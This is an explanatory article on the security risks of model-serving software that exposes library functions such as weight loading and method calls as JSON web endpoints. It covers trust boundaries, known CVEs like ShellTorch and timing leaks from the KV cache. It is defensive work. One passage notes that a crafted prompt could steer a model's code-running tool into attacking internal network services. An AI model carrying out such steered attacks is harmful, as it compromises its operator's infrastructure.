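# Security risks of exposing model-library functions as web endpoints that return JSON

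## From a library call to a web endpoint

A model library, such as PyTorch, is code that loads a machine-learning model and runs it inside one program. The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training to make its outputs useful. Model-serving software adds a serving layer, which receives requests from other programs over a network and turns them into calls to the library. Requests usually arrive over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and both requests and replies are usually in JSON, a plain text format for data. The library's developers expected trusted code in the same program to call its functions. The security risks arise because a serving layer lets anyone who can reach the server supply the arguments.

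Most of the known cases involve four servers. vLLM and SGLang are open-source servers for large language models. Triton is NVIDIA's server for models from any major framework. It passes each request to a "backend" for that model's framework, according to *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* by Wiz, a cloud security company. TorchServe came out of the PyTorch project, which no longer maintains it and plans no further bug fixes or security patches, according to PyTorch's *Management API*.

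Flaws in these servers are usually identified by a CVE number, such as CVE-2025-23319 for one in Triton. Each number refers to one record in a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, as the CVE Program's *About CVE* explains. Many flaws also have a CVSS score from 0 to 10, where 9.0 and above counts as critical. The score measures severity, not risk, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*.

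### One request, from text to tensor and back

A toy Python service shows the pattern, using PyTorch as the model library and FastAPI, a common web framework, as the serving layer.

```python
import torch
from fastapi import FastAPI, Request

app = FastAPI()
model = torch.nn.Linear(3, 1)                    # three numbers in, one out
model.load_state_dict(torch.load("weights.pt"))  # read trained weights from a file

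@app.post("/predict")
async def predict(request: Request):
    body = await request.json()
    x = torch.tensor(body["inputs"], dtype=torch.float32)
    y = model(x)
    return {"outputs": y.tolist()}
```

This very small model multiplies each of three inputs by a weight, then adds the results and one more number, the bias. Suppose the file holds the weights 0.5, −1 and 2 and a bias of 0.5. The line that starts with `@app.post` creates an endpoint, which is a web address and an HTTP method that together trigger one piece of server code. Here the endpoint POST /predict runs the function `predict`.

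A client, meaning any program that sends requests, now sends this text to the server:

```
POST /predict HTTP/1.1
Host: localhost:8000
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 27

{"inputs": [1.0, 2.0, 3.0]}
```

The first line of an HTTP request gives the method and the path. The headers after it describe the content, and the body follows a blank line. FastAPI compares the method and path with its list of endpoints and runs the matching function. HTTP puts almost no limit on what that function may do. *POST*, a section of the HTTP standard (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines the method as a request to process the enclosed data "according to the resource's own specific semantics". A POST request can therefore run a model, replace it or shut it down.

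Next, `request.json()` passes the body to a JSON parser. JSON has strings, numbers, true, false and null, which can be grouped into arrays (ordered lists) and objects (sets of named values). Its syntax comes from JavaScript, but *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) states that JSON "excludes assignment and invocation", so a JSON text cannot set a variable or call a function. Ecma International's parallel standard, *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, likewise states that "JSON itself specifies no behaviour." After parsing, the toy service holds a Python dictionary with one entry, `inputs`, whose value is a list of three numbers. Any effect these values then have comes from the server's own code.

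The library cannot calculate with a Python list, so the function converts it to a tensor, an array of numbers with a declared shape and number type. PyTorch defines *torch.Tensor* as "a multi-dimensional matrix containing elements of a single data type". A JSON array, by contrast, may mix numbers with strings, and a JSON number does not specify whether it should take up 16, 32 or 64 bits in memory. The toy service sets the type to `torch.float32`, a 32-bit number with a fractional part, and PyTorch infers the shape from how the client nested the lists.

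The function then calls the library with `model(x)`, which computes 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 0.5 = 5. It turns the resulting tensor back into a list, FastAPI writes the list out as text, and the client receives `{"outputs":[5.0]}` with HTTP status code 200, which means success.

Production servers follow the same steps but standardize more of the details. Several of them, including Triton and TorchServe, support a shared format, KServe's *Open Inference Protocol (V2 Inference Protocol)*. The client sends each input tensor with its name, shape and data type. One of KServe's examples sends the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 with the shape [2, 2] and the type UINT32 (non-negative 32-bit whole numbers). The server must read them row by row, as a table with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. A client can request a model's metadata to find out what input it takes. In the metadata, a size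 of −1 marks a dimension that may vary. If a request fails, the server must return an HTTP error status, typically 400, and a JSON object with an error message. For a language model, the input is text and the conversion step is tokenization, which cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

### Loading weights and calling methods

The toy service has two more routes.

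```python
@app.post("/load_weights")
async def load_weights(request: Request):
    body = await request.json()
    model.load_state_dict(torch.load(body["path"]))
    return {"status": "loaded"}

@app.post("/call")
async def call(request: Request):
    body = await request.json()
    method = getattr(model, body["method"])
    return {"result": str(method(*body["args"]))}
```

POST /load_weights takes a file path and passes it to the library's loader, `torch.load`. The loader reads the file, and the new weights replace the old ones while the server keeps running. POST /call takes a method name and a list of arguments, looks up the method on the model object, and calls it with those arguments. A developer could send the name `train` with the single argument `false` to switch off the model's training mode. This is convenient because one route covers every method the model has, including any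 added in later versions of the library.

Real servers contain routes that are just as short. In vLLM the code behind POST /resume, which restarts text generation after a pause, fetches the engine object, calls its `resume_generation` method and returns a JSON status. SGLang's POST /update_weights_from_disk takes a `model_path`, much as the toy's /load_weights does. The closest relative of /call is vLLM's /collective_rpc, which executes methods on the engine by name. ("RPC" stands for remote procedure call.)

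### Why developers put a network in between

A program can use a model without a web endpoint. Triton, for example, has C and Java interfaces that let developers link it directly into an application, according to NVIDIA's feature list. Most developers still choose a server, and hardware is a large part of the reason. A big model fills the memory of one or more GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, so giving every application its own copy would be wasteful. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes a server that runs one worker process for each GPU, with a background loop that feeds the workers requests from many clients at once.

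Programming language also matters, because model libraries are mostly for Python, while the applications that need a model may be written in any language. KServe's stated reason for choosing JSON is that it is "widely supported and language independent". Bray lists twenty programming languages, from ActionScript to Scheme, whose programs have used JSON to exchange data. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe REST API*, TorchServe publishes a machine-readable description of its endpoints, from which developers can generate client code for Java, Scala, C# or JavaScript.

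A route like /predict is enough for either of these reasons. Routes that change the model on a running server exist largely because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, and a trainer scores them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Producing the answers is ordinary inference, so training teams use a server such as vLLM or SGLang for it. After each training step, the server's copy of the weights is out of date, and the trainer has to replace it.

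Teams used to write their own code for this. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, found that most training frameworks had ended up with very similar versions, and they replaced these with a standard set of four operations:

1. `init_weight_transfer_engine` opens a channel between the trainer and the server's workers, once, before training begins.
2. `start_weight_update` prepares the workers to receive weights.
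3. `update_weights` transfers some or all of the weights, in as many calls as necessary.
4. `finish_weight_update` does any processing that the new weights still need, such as converting them to a more compact number format.

The server is often still handling requests when new weights are ready, so vLLM also has pause and resume operations. A pause can abort the running requests, wait for them to finish, or freeze them so that they continue under the new weights. SGLang has its own versions of these operations and accepts weights in three ways: from a file on disk, as tensors in memory that it shares with the trainer, or over a network channel between GPUs.

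The traffic can be heavy. Hao and colleagues report that when one team tested vLLM's operations with 16 eight-GPU machines for inference and another 16 for training, the system stayed stable for more than 100 training steps. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a faster transfer method for SGLang. The trainer first queries the server to learn how the model is divided among its GPUs and where the weights sit in memory, then plans which training process sends which weights to which inference process. A server that supports such methods has to reveal a good deal about its internals.

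Very little of this data travels as JSON. An example script from vLLM starts a server with dummy weights, so its output is gibberish. The script then pauses the server, sends it real weights and resumes it, after which the output makes sense. The script sends its commands over HTTP, but the weights go over NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. A short JSON request can therefore cause an entire model to be replaced.

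### Inference endpoints and control endpoints

The routes so far fall into two groups. Inference endpoints return output from the model, and end users need them. Control endpoints change or inspect the server itself, for example by loading weights or pausing work, and are for operators and training programs.

| Toy route | Kind | Similar endpoints in real servers |
|---|---|---|
| POST /predict | inference | /v1/completions in vLLM; /v2/models/(name)/infer in KServe's protocol |
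| POST /load_weights | control | /update_weights_from_disk in SGLang; POST /models in TorchServe, which takes a file name or a web address |
| POST /call | control | /collective_rpc in vLLM |

Servers differ in how strictly they separate the groups. TorchServe uses separate ports, which are numbers that direct incoming connections to particular programs on a machine. Inference uses port 8080 and management uses 8081, and by default both accept connections only from the same machine. Registering or deleting a model also requires a start-up option and a management token. SGLang requires a special administrator key for all its endpoints for weight updates and pausing. If the operator has not set one, the server refuses those requests with status code 403, even if they include the ordinary API key.

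Triton operators choose a "model control mode" at start-up. NVIDIA specifies that in NONE mode, the server returns an error for any request to load or unload a model. Operators can also require separate credentials for inference and model control, a feature that NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* still labels as beta.

Sources differ on whether vLLM's weight-transfer endpoints require the operator to set `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` to 1. Hao and colleagues and vLLM's *Weight Transfer* both say they do. vLLM's *Security* lists /collective_rpc among the endpoints that depend on the variable, but it lists /update_weights and /init_weight_transfer_engine separately, as operational endpoints, without mentioning the variable. An operator who needs to know would do better to check which routes the installed version responds to.

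### The public port and the internal sockets

The toy service is a single process, but a large server usually runs several that must exchange data. In vLLM, an API server process handles HTTP, tokenizes the text and streams results back to clients. It passes the work to an "engine core" process over sockets, which are channels for sending data between processes. Triton's Python backend has a similar split on one machine. According to Wiz, a C++ component receives the request, a separate "stub" process loads and runs the model, and the two exchange data through a region of shared memory.

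Clients are supposed to see only the HTTP port, but when a vLLM deployment runs on several machines, its internal channels also cross a network. These channels carry pieces of the model's computation, coordination messages between workers, and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. vLLM's developers describe all traffic between machines as insecure by default and tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network, with a firewall that blocks every incoming connection except those to the API port.

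The firewall matters even when vLLM runs on a single machine. PyTorch's component for coordinating processes, which vLLM uses there too, can open its own port, which listens on every network interface by default. vLLM can also open a port for gRPC, a binary alternative to JSON over HTTP, if the operator asks for one. Clients can use it without credentials to request text, pause the engine or begin a weight update that the operator has configured. The developers intend this port for trusted programs on a private network, but it uses the same host address as the HTTP server, so only the operator's firewall and network keep it private.

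## How wrapping a function moves the trust boundary

The toy service's POST /load_weights runs the same `torch.load` that a researcher might run in a notebook, an interactive document for trying out code. The two cases differ in who can call the function and what that person could already do.

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parties with different authority. A party's authority is everything the system allows it to do, such as reading a file or replacing a model. A running program (a process) has the authority of the user account that started it, and all its functions share that authority. A call between those functions therefore crosses no trust boundary, while a request from a stranger's laptop does.

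Other definitions rely more on trust. *Threat Modeling*, a guide by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues to Microsoft's method for finding design flaws, places the boundary between trusted and untrusted elements, and concedes that it is perhaps the most subjective part of a system diagram. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, places it between untrusted data and data assumed to be trustworthy. Data crosses this boundary by passing through validation code. Authority is easier to check than trust, because whether a client could already read a certain file is a question of fact, while trusting the client is a judgement.

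According to Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, the word "trust" confused some students, so the new edition of a textbook shortens "trust boundary" to "boundary". The post also notes that engineers use "boundary" for the place, the policy that should apply there, and the mechanism that enforces the policy. In the toy service, the line `@app.post("/load_weights")` creates the place, but nobody has written a policy or a mechanism. Before the function was wrapped, people crossed the boundary by logging in to the machine. Now they can also cross it by sending arguments to that function.

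### Five assumptions of a local call

Library authors seldom write down who is supposed to call a function, because the caller is obviously other code in the same program. That leads to five assumptions:

1. The caller already has all the authority of the process.
2. The arguments come from code that the developer can read.
3. The cost of a call falls on whoever makes it.
4. Return values and error messages stay inside the program.
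5. If the function crashes the program, only the caller suffers.

When a remote client calls `torch.load` through a web endpoint, the function still opens files with the server's authority, even though the client may have no account on the machine. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy if someone with less authority tricks it into misusing its own.

In a notebook, a developer can search the code for every call to `torch.load` and see which path each one passes, but a code search can't find a path that arrives in a JSON request. Having the official client send only sensible values doesn't help, because an attacker is, as Hernan and colleagues put it, "under no obligation to use your tools or respect your protocols". They advise designers to model the client as an outside party who can send anything.

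An inefficient loop in a local program mostly wastes its author's time, but a short request to a server can tie up someone else's hardware. In vLLM, for example, a client can set `n`, the number of answers to generate for one prompt, and memory use and processor time rise in proportion. vLLM rejects values above 16,384 by default, and its developers suggest a limit of 64 or 128 for public servers.

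Return values now leave the program as well. An error message containing a full file path helps a developer, but it shows a stranger how the server's disk is organized. The toy's /call endpoint goes further and sends the client whatever the chosen method returned, as text.

When a function runs in the same program as its caller, a crash takes down both. On a network, one component can fail while the rest keep running. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) calls this partial failure and treats it as accidental. But an attacker can also crash the server deliberately, and the attacker's own program will keep running while all the server's other clients lose service.

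Waldo and colleagues at Sun Microsystems argued against systems that made remote calls look exactly like local ones so that programmers could decide later which machine would run each part of an application. They listed four differences that such systems hid. A remote call took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one. A pointer, which gives a location in one program's memory, means nothing in another program. Remote components can fail separately, and their calls can arrive at the same time in any order. Waldo's group thought engineers might one day hide the first two differences, but never the last two, partial failure and concurrency.

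The paper's list does not include trust, and the paper does not discuss hostile callers. It mentions security only in passing, as one of the needs its opponents expected to meet by choosing the right connection between components. Citing the paper for the claim that remote calls are dangerous extends its argument.

Waldo and colleagues argue that some faults lie in an interface and cannot be fixed by improving the code behind it. In one of their examples, an application sends a job to a queue, gets no reply in time and sends the job again, so the job runs twice. The queue's vendor cannot fix this, because jobs have no identifying number and the standard interface has no place for one. The argument extends naturally to `torch.load`. None of its parameters identifies the person making the request, so the function cannot refuse an unauthorized person, however well it is written. For objects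 with both local and remote callers, Waldo and colleagues recommend two interfaces, which may share an implementation. A remote version of the loader could, for example, accept the name of an approved model and leave file paths to local code.

### "It only forwards the call"

A developer who adds /load_weights to a service might reason as follows:

- `torch.load` is safe, since countless programs use it every day.
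- /load_weights only forwards its argument to `torch.load`.
- Therefore /load_weights is safe.

The argument fails even if both premises are true, because "safe" changes meaning between the first premise and the conclusion. In the first premise it means safe when used by people who already control the process, while in the conclusion it means safe when used by anyone who can reach the port. The second premise, which sounds reassuring, means that the endpoint adds no check of its own.

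How safe a function is depends on who can call it. An endpoint can give a caller at most the abilities that the server process has and the caller lacks. Code already running in the process has all of those abilities, so it gains nothing. A stranger can do almost nothing on the server without the endpoint, so the endpoint could give them nearly all of the process's abilities.

Most functions give the client only part of that. /predict lets a client run one small model on three numbers, whereas a function that runs code sent by the client lets the client do anything the process can do. An operator can reduce the danger by reducing the process's authority, narrowing the function, or admitting only callers who already have most of that authority. The security policy for TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, similarly requires anyone who reports a flaw to explain who could exploit it and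 what they would gain.

### The weight loader in a notebook and on a server

Weight files can contain pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. A researcher who hides code in a weight file and loads it in a notebook gains no new access, since they could run the same code directly in a cell.

If a researcher loads a stranger's model file in a notebook, the stranger can also influence what the function call does, because any code in the file would run with all the researcher's permissions. PyTorch's *Security Policy* therefore treats running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. The trust boundary in the notebook lies between the file's author and the researcher, who decides whether to open it.

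Behind /load_weights, the client decides whether to load a file. The severity score of a recent PyTorch flaw, CVE-2026-24747, suggests how much this matters. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode meant to accept weights and refuse code. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt memory even in this mode and might let an attacker run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. Its CVSS score is 8.8, just below critical, and assumes that a person has to take part, in this case by loading the file. If that input changes to "no user interaction" and the others stay the same, the score rises to 9.8.

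An endpoint that loads any path it receives moves the trust boundary, but the attacker must first get a file to a place where the server can read it, such as an upload folder. In TorchServe, the attacker can skip this step if the settings allow remote models, because the endpoint that registers a model can fetch it from a web address. Kroll, a security consultancy that tested TorchServe in 2024, concluded that any inference server that loads new models through an API could in theory be abused in a similar way.

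Even without a malicious file, the client can change the answers every other user gets by sending the path of an old or unfinished model.

### Private networks, paying customers and one's own laptop

Many operators would rely on a private network to keep strangers from reaching their server. This is a good defence if everyone on the network already has the server's authority, or could have it without harm, but other people and machines tend to join over time. Before version 0.11.1, TorchServe had no authentication by default and relied on accepting connections only from its own machine. Kroll points out that operators had a strong reason to accept connections from other machines, since a model needs expensive hardware and the applications that use it usually run elsewhere. Once they did, a single mistake in a firewall rule could expose the server.

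Attackers can also run code on a private network without breaking into it. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs Python code written by the language model. The code runs in a container, separated from the rest of the machine, but by default it can still use the machine's network connection. vLLM's developers warn that someone who steers the model with a crafted prompt might use the tool to attack internal services, including PyTorch's unprotected ports.

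Paying customers are a harder case, because the operator knows who they are and wants them to use the server. An API key identifies the customer but does not give them the server's authority, so P − C is still large. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says the biggest complication of shared remote systems is that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user". In vLLM, an operator can allow clients to load adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The endpoint for this accepts the same key as the endpoint for generating text. The feature is off by default, and vLLM's developers advise operators who turn it on to restrict it to administrators by other means.

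Once a function serves more than one customer, customers also need protection from each other. When a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one, vLLM reuses results from its KV cache, which saves work and makes the reply start sooner. A customer can therefore guess the start of someone else's prompt, send it, and time the reply to check the guess (CVE-2025-46570). In research that vLLM cites, reply times separated right guesses from wrong ones with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a shared beginning of only eight tokens. Operators can prevent this by adding a secret value, or salt, to each customer's requests, so that only requests with the same salt share results. They have to set this up themselves, and they lose some of the savings from reuse.

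Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, users should share as little machinery as possible, because anything shared may carry information from one user to another. They therefore recommended a library procedure that each user can treat as their own over a single procedure that all users share. Model serving shares machinery to use hardware efficiently, so its developers have to deal with the leaks that the principle was meant to prevent.

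The third case is a tool that accepts connections only from the developer's own laptop. The developer started the process and already has all its authority, but scripts on any web page they open can also call the tool. These scripts run in the developer's browser and can send requests to localhost, the address that always refers to the machine in use. The requests come from the same laptop, so the server accepts them. Browsers normally stop the script from reading the reply, but for /load_weights the request alone is enough. Browsers also check with the server before sending a request labelled as JSON. A script can avoid this check by labelling the request as plain text, because the toy service parses the body as JSON whatever its label. Recent versions of Chrome ask the user before letting a public website contact the local machine, so some protection now depends on the user's answer.

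Waldo and colleagues treated calls between two programs on one machine as a middle ground between local and remote calls, since a single operating system manages both programs and can detect when one fails. That is reasonable for failures but not for authority, because the address shows only which machine a request came from, and the author of the web page that sent it may have no authority on that machine.

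### Privilege, mediation and defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder described a "protected subsystem", a set of programs and data that outsiders can use only through specified entry points, so that the programs inside control every operation on the data. A well-designed model service fits this description, but the toy's /call endpoint does not, because it lets the client pick the entry point.

Three of their eight design principles directly affect P − C. Least privilege means that every program should run with the least authority it needs, which makes P smaller. The toy service needs only to read one folder of weights and answer requests. If it runs under an account limited to those tasks, an attacker who takes over the process gets only the weights and use of the processor. Running it under the developer's own account also exposes the developer's files and passwords.

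Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, maintenance and shutdown. Servers often check one route and miss another that leads to the same function. vLLM's API key protects paths that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference, but /invocations runs the same inference functions without a key. Some control endpoints, including /pause and /update_weights where available, also need no key. TorchServe had a similar gap. According to Kroll, its HTTP ports accepted only local connections, but its gRPC ports, which offer the same functions, did not have this restriction until version 0.11.

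Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless someone has permitted it, so anything nobody has thought about stays closed. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that if a list of permitted things is missing an entry, a legitimate user gets refused and complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden things lets people in and may never show up in normal use. vLLM applies the principle to plugins that add new endpoints, loading only those the operator names. For the server as a whole, its developers recommend putting a reverse proxy in front that forwards only requests on an approved list.

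The principles are meant as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves a closer look, but the reviewer may find that the violation does not matter in that setting. Much of the disagreement between library developers and security researchers is about whether a particular violation matters.

### Who is responsible

PyTorch's developers state that `torch.distributed`, which coordinates several processes, does not check authorization or encrypt messages. It accepts connections from anywhere and runs the work it receives, so anyone with access to the network can run code as the user who started PyTorch. The developers intend it for internal communication only and say they left out the checks for performance. Under their policy, none of this counts as a vulnerability.

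TensorFlow's policy describes its distributed server in nearly the same words. Under that policy, a flaw counts only if it affects a use the policy presents as safe. llama.cpp is a popular program that runs language models on ordinary computers, and its *Security Policy* tells users not to run its HTTP server on an untrusted network. The project accepts reports of some flaws in that server, but not of bugs that let an attacker make it unavailable.

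vLLM's developers take a similar position on Ray, a system that spreads Python work across many machines. They treat a whole Ray cluster as a single trust domain, in which anyone who can run code has the same standing as the main server process. Ray's own developers assume that anyone who can connect to a cluster can run code on all of it, so vLLM's developers see little point in adding barriers inside. (Attackers have exploited Ray clusters that their owners left open to the internet.) By default, vLLM copies the main process's environment variables to every worker, apart from a short list of exceptions. These variables often include passwords for cloud storage and other services. Here the reasoning is weaker. Someone who can run code on a worker has the authority of the cluster, but may not have had access to the company's storage, and the copied password provides it. Operators can add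 names to the list of exceptions, which is the kind of list that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

Researchers have repeatedly reported PyTorch's behaviour as a flaw. In June 2024, Benatto (2024) recorded a report in Red Hat's bug tracker that PyTorch's framework for remote calls did not verify which functions it was asked to run, so an attacker could make it execute commands. The report's entry in the CVE catalogue, CVE-2024-5480, was later rejected. An advisory about the same framework, with a severity of 9.8, was withdrawn, and Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory* gives the reason as "known functionality of PyTorch". Another entry, CVE-2024-48063, is still in the catalogue, but Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* reproduces its note that several parties dispute it because the behaviour is intended.

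These disagreements affect people who have never used the feature. In a PyTorch developer forum thread, *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user had upgraded PyTorch because a security scanner rated it high-risk, but the new version got the same warning. Other participants pointed to the rejected CVE and the security policy. The user passed this on, and the team in charge of the scanner removed the warning.

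Version numbers can also mislead by suggesting that an upgrade removes the risk. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) lists CVE-2024-48063 as fixed in PyTorch 2.5.0, but the policy that came with version 2.6.0 still warns that anyone on the network can run code, so an operator who upgrades to clear the entry still needs a private network.

Both sides have a case, and the subtraction helps to show when each applies. On a cluster where every machine and every user belongs to one team, P − C is close to empty, and PyTorch's developers are right that the behaviour gives nobody anything new. If another product then connects that cluster to outsiders, that product is at fault. The developers' position is weaker when the software's own defaults undermine the setting it relies on. For example, PyTorch's coordinating component opens a port to every network, and many people who run vLLM on a single machine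 will not know that the port exists.

Part of the disagreement is over what developers promise to defend. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* quotes the security specialist Crispin Cowan, who says that Microsoft in practice reserves the term "security boundary" for a trust boundary that it has defended robustly for a long time. By that usage, PyTorch's developers have declined to promise a defence. Even without that promise, a stranger and the process have different authority, and someone has to manage the difference.

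vLLM's *Security Policy* grades flaws partly by the access an attacker needs beforehand. Remote code execution is critical if it requires no privileges, and usually high, one level lower, if it works only in a deployment across several machines or requires privileged network access. Kroll found TorchServe's missing authentication and its code execution "hard to classify" as vulnerabilities because the software was designed that way. TorchServe's developers nevertheless turned on token authorization by default in version 0.11.1, which also won't load remote models until the operator lists the permitted addresses.

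## Dangerous functions and how servers expose them by accident

An exposed dangerous function is a harmful function that people can reach through an interface without proper restriction. MITRE's *CWE-749*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, describes two ways it can arise: the developers never meant outsiders to call the function, or they meant only a limited group to call it and failed to keep everyone else out. The toy service has an example of each. Its developer wrote POST /call to switch off training mode, but the route also reaches every other method of the model object, including many the developer has never looked at. POST /load_weights is for the operator, but anyone who can reach the port can use it.

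MITRE's entry for this weakness dates from 2008, and its examples are Java programs, mobile apps and ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages use components of Windows programs. MITRE describes the weakness as under-reported and rates the likelihood of an attack as low, but it last revised that rating in 2017, before TorchServe, vLLM or SGLang existed.

### A password does not make a function harmless

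MITRE's related entry *CWE-306* covers missing authentication, where a product runs a critical function without checking who is calling it. A function is critical here if it needs a proven identity or uses a lot of resources. The two weaknesses are distinct but often occur together, as in /load_weights.

vLLM's /collective_rpc runs any method of the engine. A password would keep strangers out, but everyone who had the password could still run any method, and so could anyone who stole it. There would be fewer callers, but P − C, the process's abilities minus the caller's, could be as large as before for each of them. A health check is the opposite case. vLLM's /health tells anyone who asks whether the server is running. It has no authentication and hardly needs any, because a stranger learns almost nothing from the answer.

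Missing authentication and exposed dangerous functions also need different fixes. A developer fixes missing authentication by checking the caller's identity. For dangerous functions, MITRE recommends listing everything the interface exposes and deciding whether each function should be available to all users, only a few privileged users, or nobody. A login helps with the functions meant for privileged users, but functions that nobody should call directly need to be removed from the interface.

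MITRE describes developers who authenticate callers on a program's main channel, then open a second, unauthenticated channel that they assume is private. vLLM's optional gRPC port fits this description, and vLLM's developers warn that anyone who can reach it may be able to shut down the engine.

### Five kinds of harm

Dangerous functions in model servers let a stranger do one or more of these things:

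- run code of their own choice with the server's authority
- change the model, by replacing its weights, adding an adapter or leaving an update half finished
- read secrets, such as passwords and configuration, or copy the weights
- reach files on the server's disk, or machines on its network that the stranger cannot contact directly
- consume resources, from free use of the GPUs to stopping the service for everyone else

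Letting an attacker run code is the worst outcome, because code inside the server process can usually do everything else on the list. How the other outcomes rank depends on who runs the server. Copying the weights does no harm if the model is already public, but it could be the most expensive loss for a company that trained its own. An hour's interruption may be trivial for a research group but costly for a business with paying customers.

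### Letting the client name the function

The toy's /call looks up whatever method name the client sends, and real projects have released the same design. Gradio is a Python library for building web pages around machine-learning models. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-1561 Detail* (2024), Gradio's /component_server endpoint let a client call any method of the `Component` class with arguments the client chose. An attacker could call `move_resource_to_block_cache()` to copy a file on the host machine into a temporary directory, then download the copy. Apps on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, were also affected, and there an attacker might obtain API keys and other credentials from environment variables.

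The method is harmless when local code calls it with a file the page's author chose. It comes from a different class, `Block`, so a developer who reviewed only `Component`'s code could easily miss it. NVD's April 2024 record gives no fixed version, so anyone still running a Gradio app from that time should move to a current release.

Android had the same problem years earlier. An app could offer one of its Java objects to the scripts on a web page, and before Android 4.2 those scripts could call all the object's methods, including inherited ones. MITRE explains how a malicious page could use such an object to reach the rest of the app, and send text messages if the app had permission to. Since version 4.2, scripts can call only the methods that the developer has marked as callable.

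The toy service can use the same repair:

```python
from fastapi import HTTPException

ALLOWED = {"stop_training_mode": model.eval}

@app.post("/call")
async def call(request: Request):
    body = await request.json()
    method = ALLOWED.get(body["method"])
    if method is None:
        raise HTTPException(status_code=404)
    method()
    return {"status": "done"}
```

The client can now call only one method, and methods added in later versions of PyTorch stay out of reach until the developer lists them. Listing a method does not make it safe, however. On Android too, a malicious page can still call a marked method and steal whatever it returns.

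vLLM's /collective_rpc has no such list. In version 0.14.0, the route reads a method name from the JSON body, returns an error if there is none, and otherwise passes the name and the arguments to the engine. A comment in vLLM's code explains that the route passes only strings as arguments, for security, and leaves it to the chosen method to convert them. This is a weak limit. The code expresses it as a type annotation, which Python does not enforce, and the route has no other check on types. A string is also quite enough to name a file.

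Other packages on the machine can add methods to vLLM's workers, as vLLM's *Endpoint Plugins* describes, and so extend what /collective_rpc can reach. By default, vLLM loads any such package it finds. To know everything the route can do, an operator would have to read the code of the engine and of every installed plugin.

### TorchServe's open management port

TorchServe's management functions had their own fixed routes, and the documentation described the port as private. In July 2023 Oligo Security, a security company, reported a group of flaws that it called ShellTorch. Together they let a stranger take over a TorchServe server without a password:

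1. The attacker connects to the management port. TorchServe's documentation said that this port accepted connections only from the same machine, but the configuration file supplied with the software made it listen on every network interface. It required no credentials.
2. The attacker asks the server to register a workflow, which is a chain of models, and supplies a web address for its files. TorchServe had a setting called `allowed_urls` to restrict such addresses, but by default it accepted any address. This flaw is CVE-2023-43654, with a score of 9.8.
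3. The server downloads the files into its model folder.
4. The server loads them. TorchServe models come with a Python file that handles requests, so the attacker's code runs with the server's authority.

Oligo found another way to run code in the last step. TorchServe read configuration files using a library's unsafe mode, which let an attacker create program objects of their choice through a malicious file (CVE-2022-1471, scored 9.9).

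TorchServe's design relied on its management port being private, so one wrong line in a configuration file removed the protection everywhere. With a private port, each design choice is defensible. The port can do without a password if only the operator's own machine can reach it. Operators may well want to fetch models from many addresses, and a model they have picked themselves may bring its own Python code.

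Operators were unlikely to notice the open default, because TorchServe's container start-up script printed the private address 127.0.0.1 whatever the real setting was, and the documentation listed `allowed_urls` under performance tuning. Container images from Amazon and Google had the same default.

The repairs came in stages. Amazon updated its images on September 12, 2023. TorchServe 0.8.2 only added a warning about unrestricted addresses, so Oligo Security told operators to upgrade, close the management port to other machines and list their trusted addresses. On October 2, Meta, which maintained TorchServe with Amazon, corrected the port's default. Version 0.11.1 later required a token by default and let clients register or delete models on a running server only if the operator had allowed it. The project has since ended, so people who still run TorchServe can expect no patches for new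 flaws.

### A key that protects only some paths

vLLM operators can set an API key, and the server then decides from the beginning of each request's path whether to ask for it. An older version of vLLM's code skipped the check for any path that did not start with /v1. The current list of protected beginnings is /v1, /v2, /inference and /cohere.

A server can expose the same function at more than one path. vLLM makes its scoring function available at both /v1/score and /score, and its reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance, at both /v1/rerank and /rerank. Only the /v1 path in each pair requires the API key. The /invocations path, which vLLM's developers call "particularly concerning", gives access to the main inference functions without a key. It exists for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models.

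Some of these authentication gaps are deliberate. When vLLM runs in a mode that accepts and returns only tokens, a client needs the API key to cancel running requests through `/inference/v1/abort_requests`, but can cancel them without a key through `/abort_requests`, which vLLM's *Online Serving* describes as an unauthenticated alias.

Under this scheme, a new route is unprotected unless its path happens to match. An earlier edition of vLLM's endpoint list included /inference/v1/generate, which generates text, among the routes that needed no key, although it needs one now. Following the principle of fail-safe defaults, the server could instead require the key everywhere except on a short list of harmless paths such as /health. A new route that developers forgot about would then still require the key.

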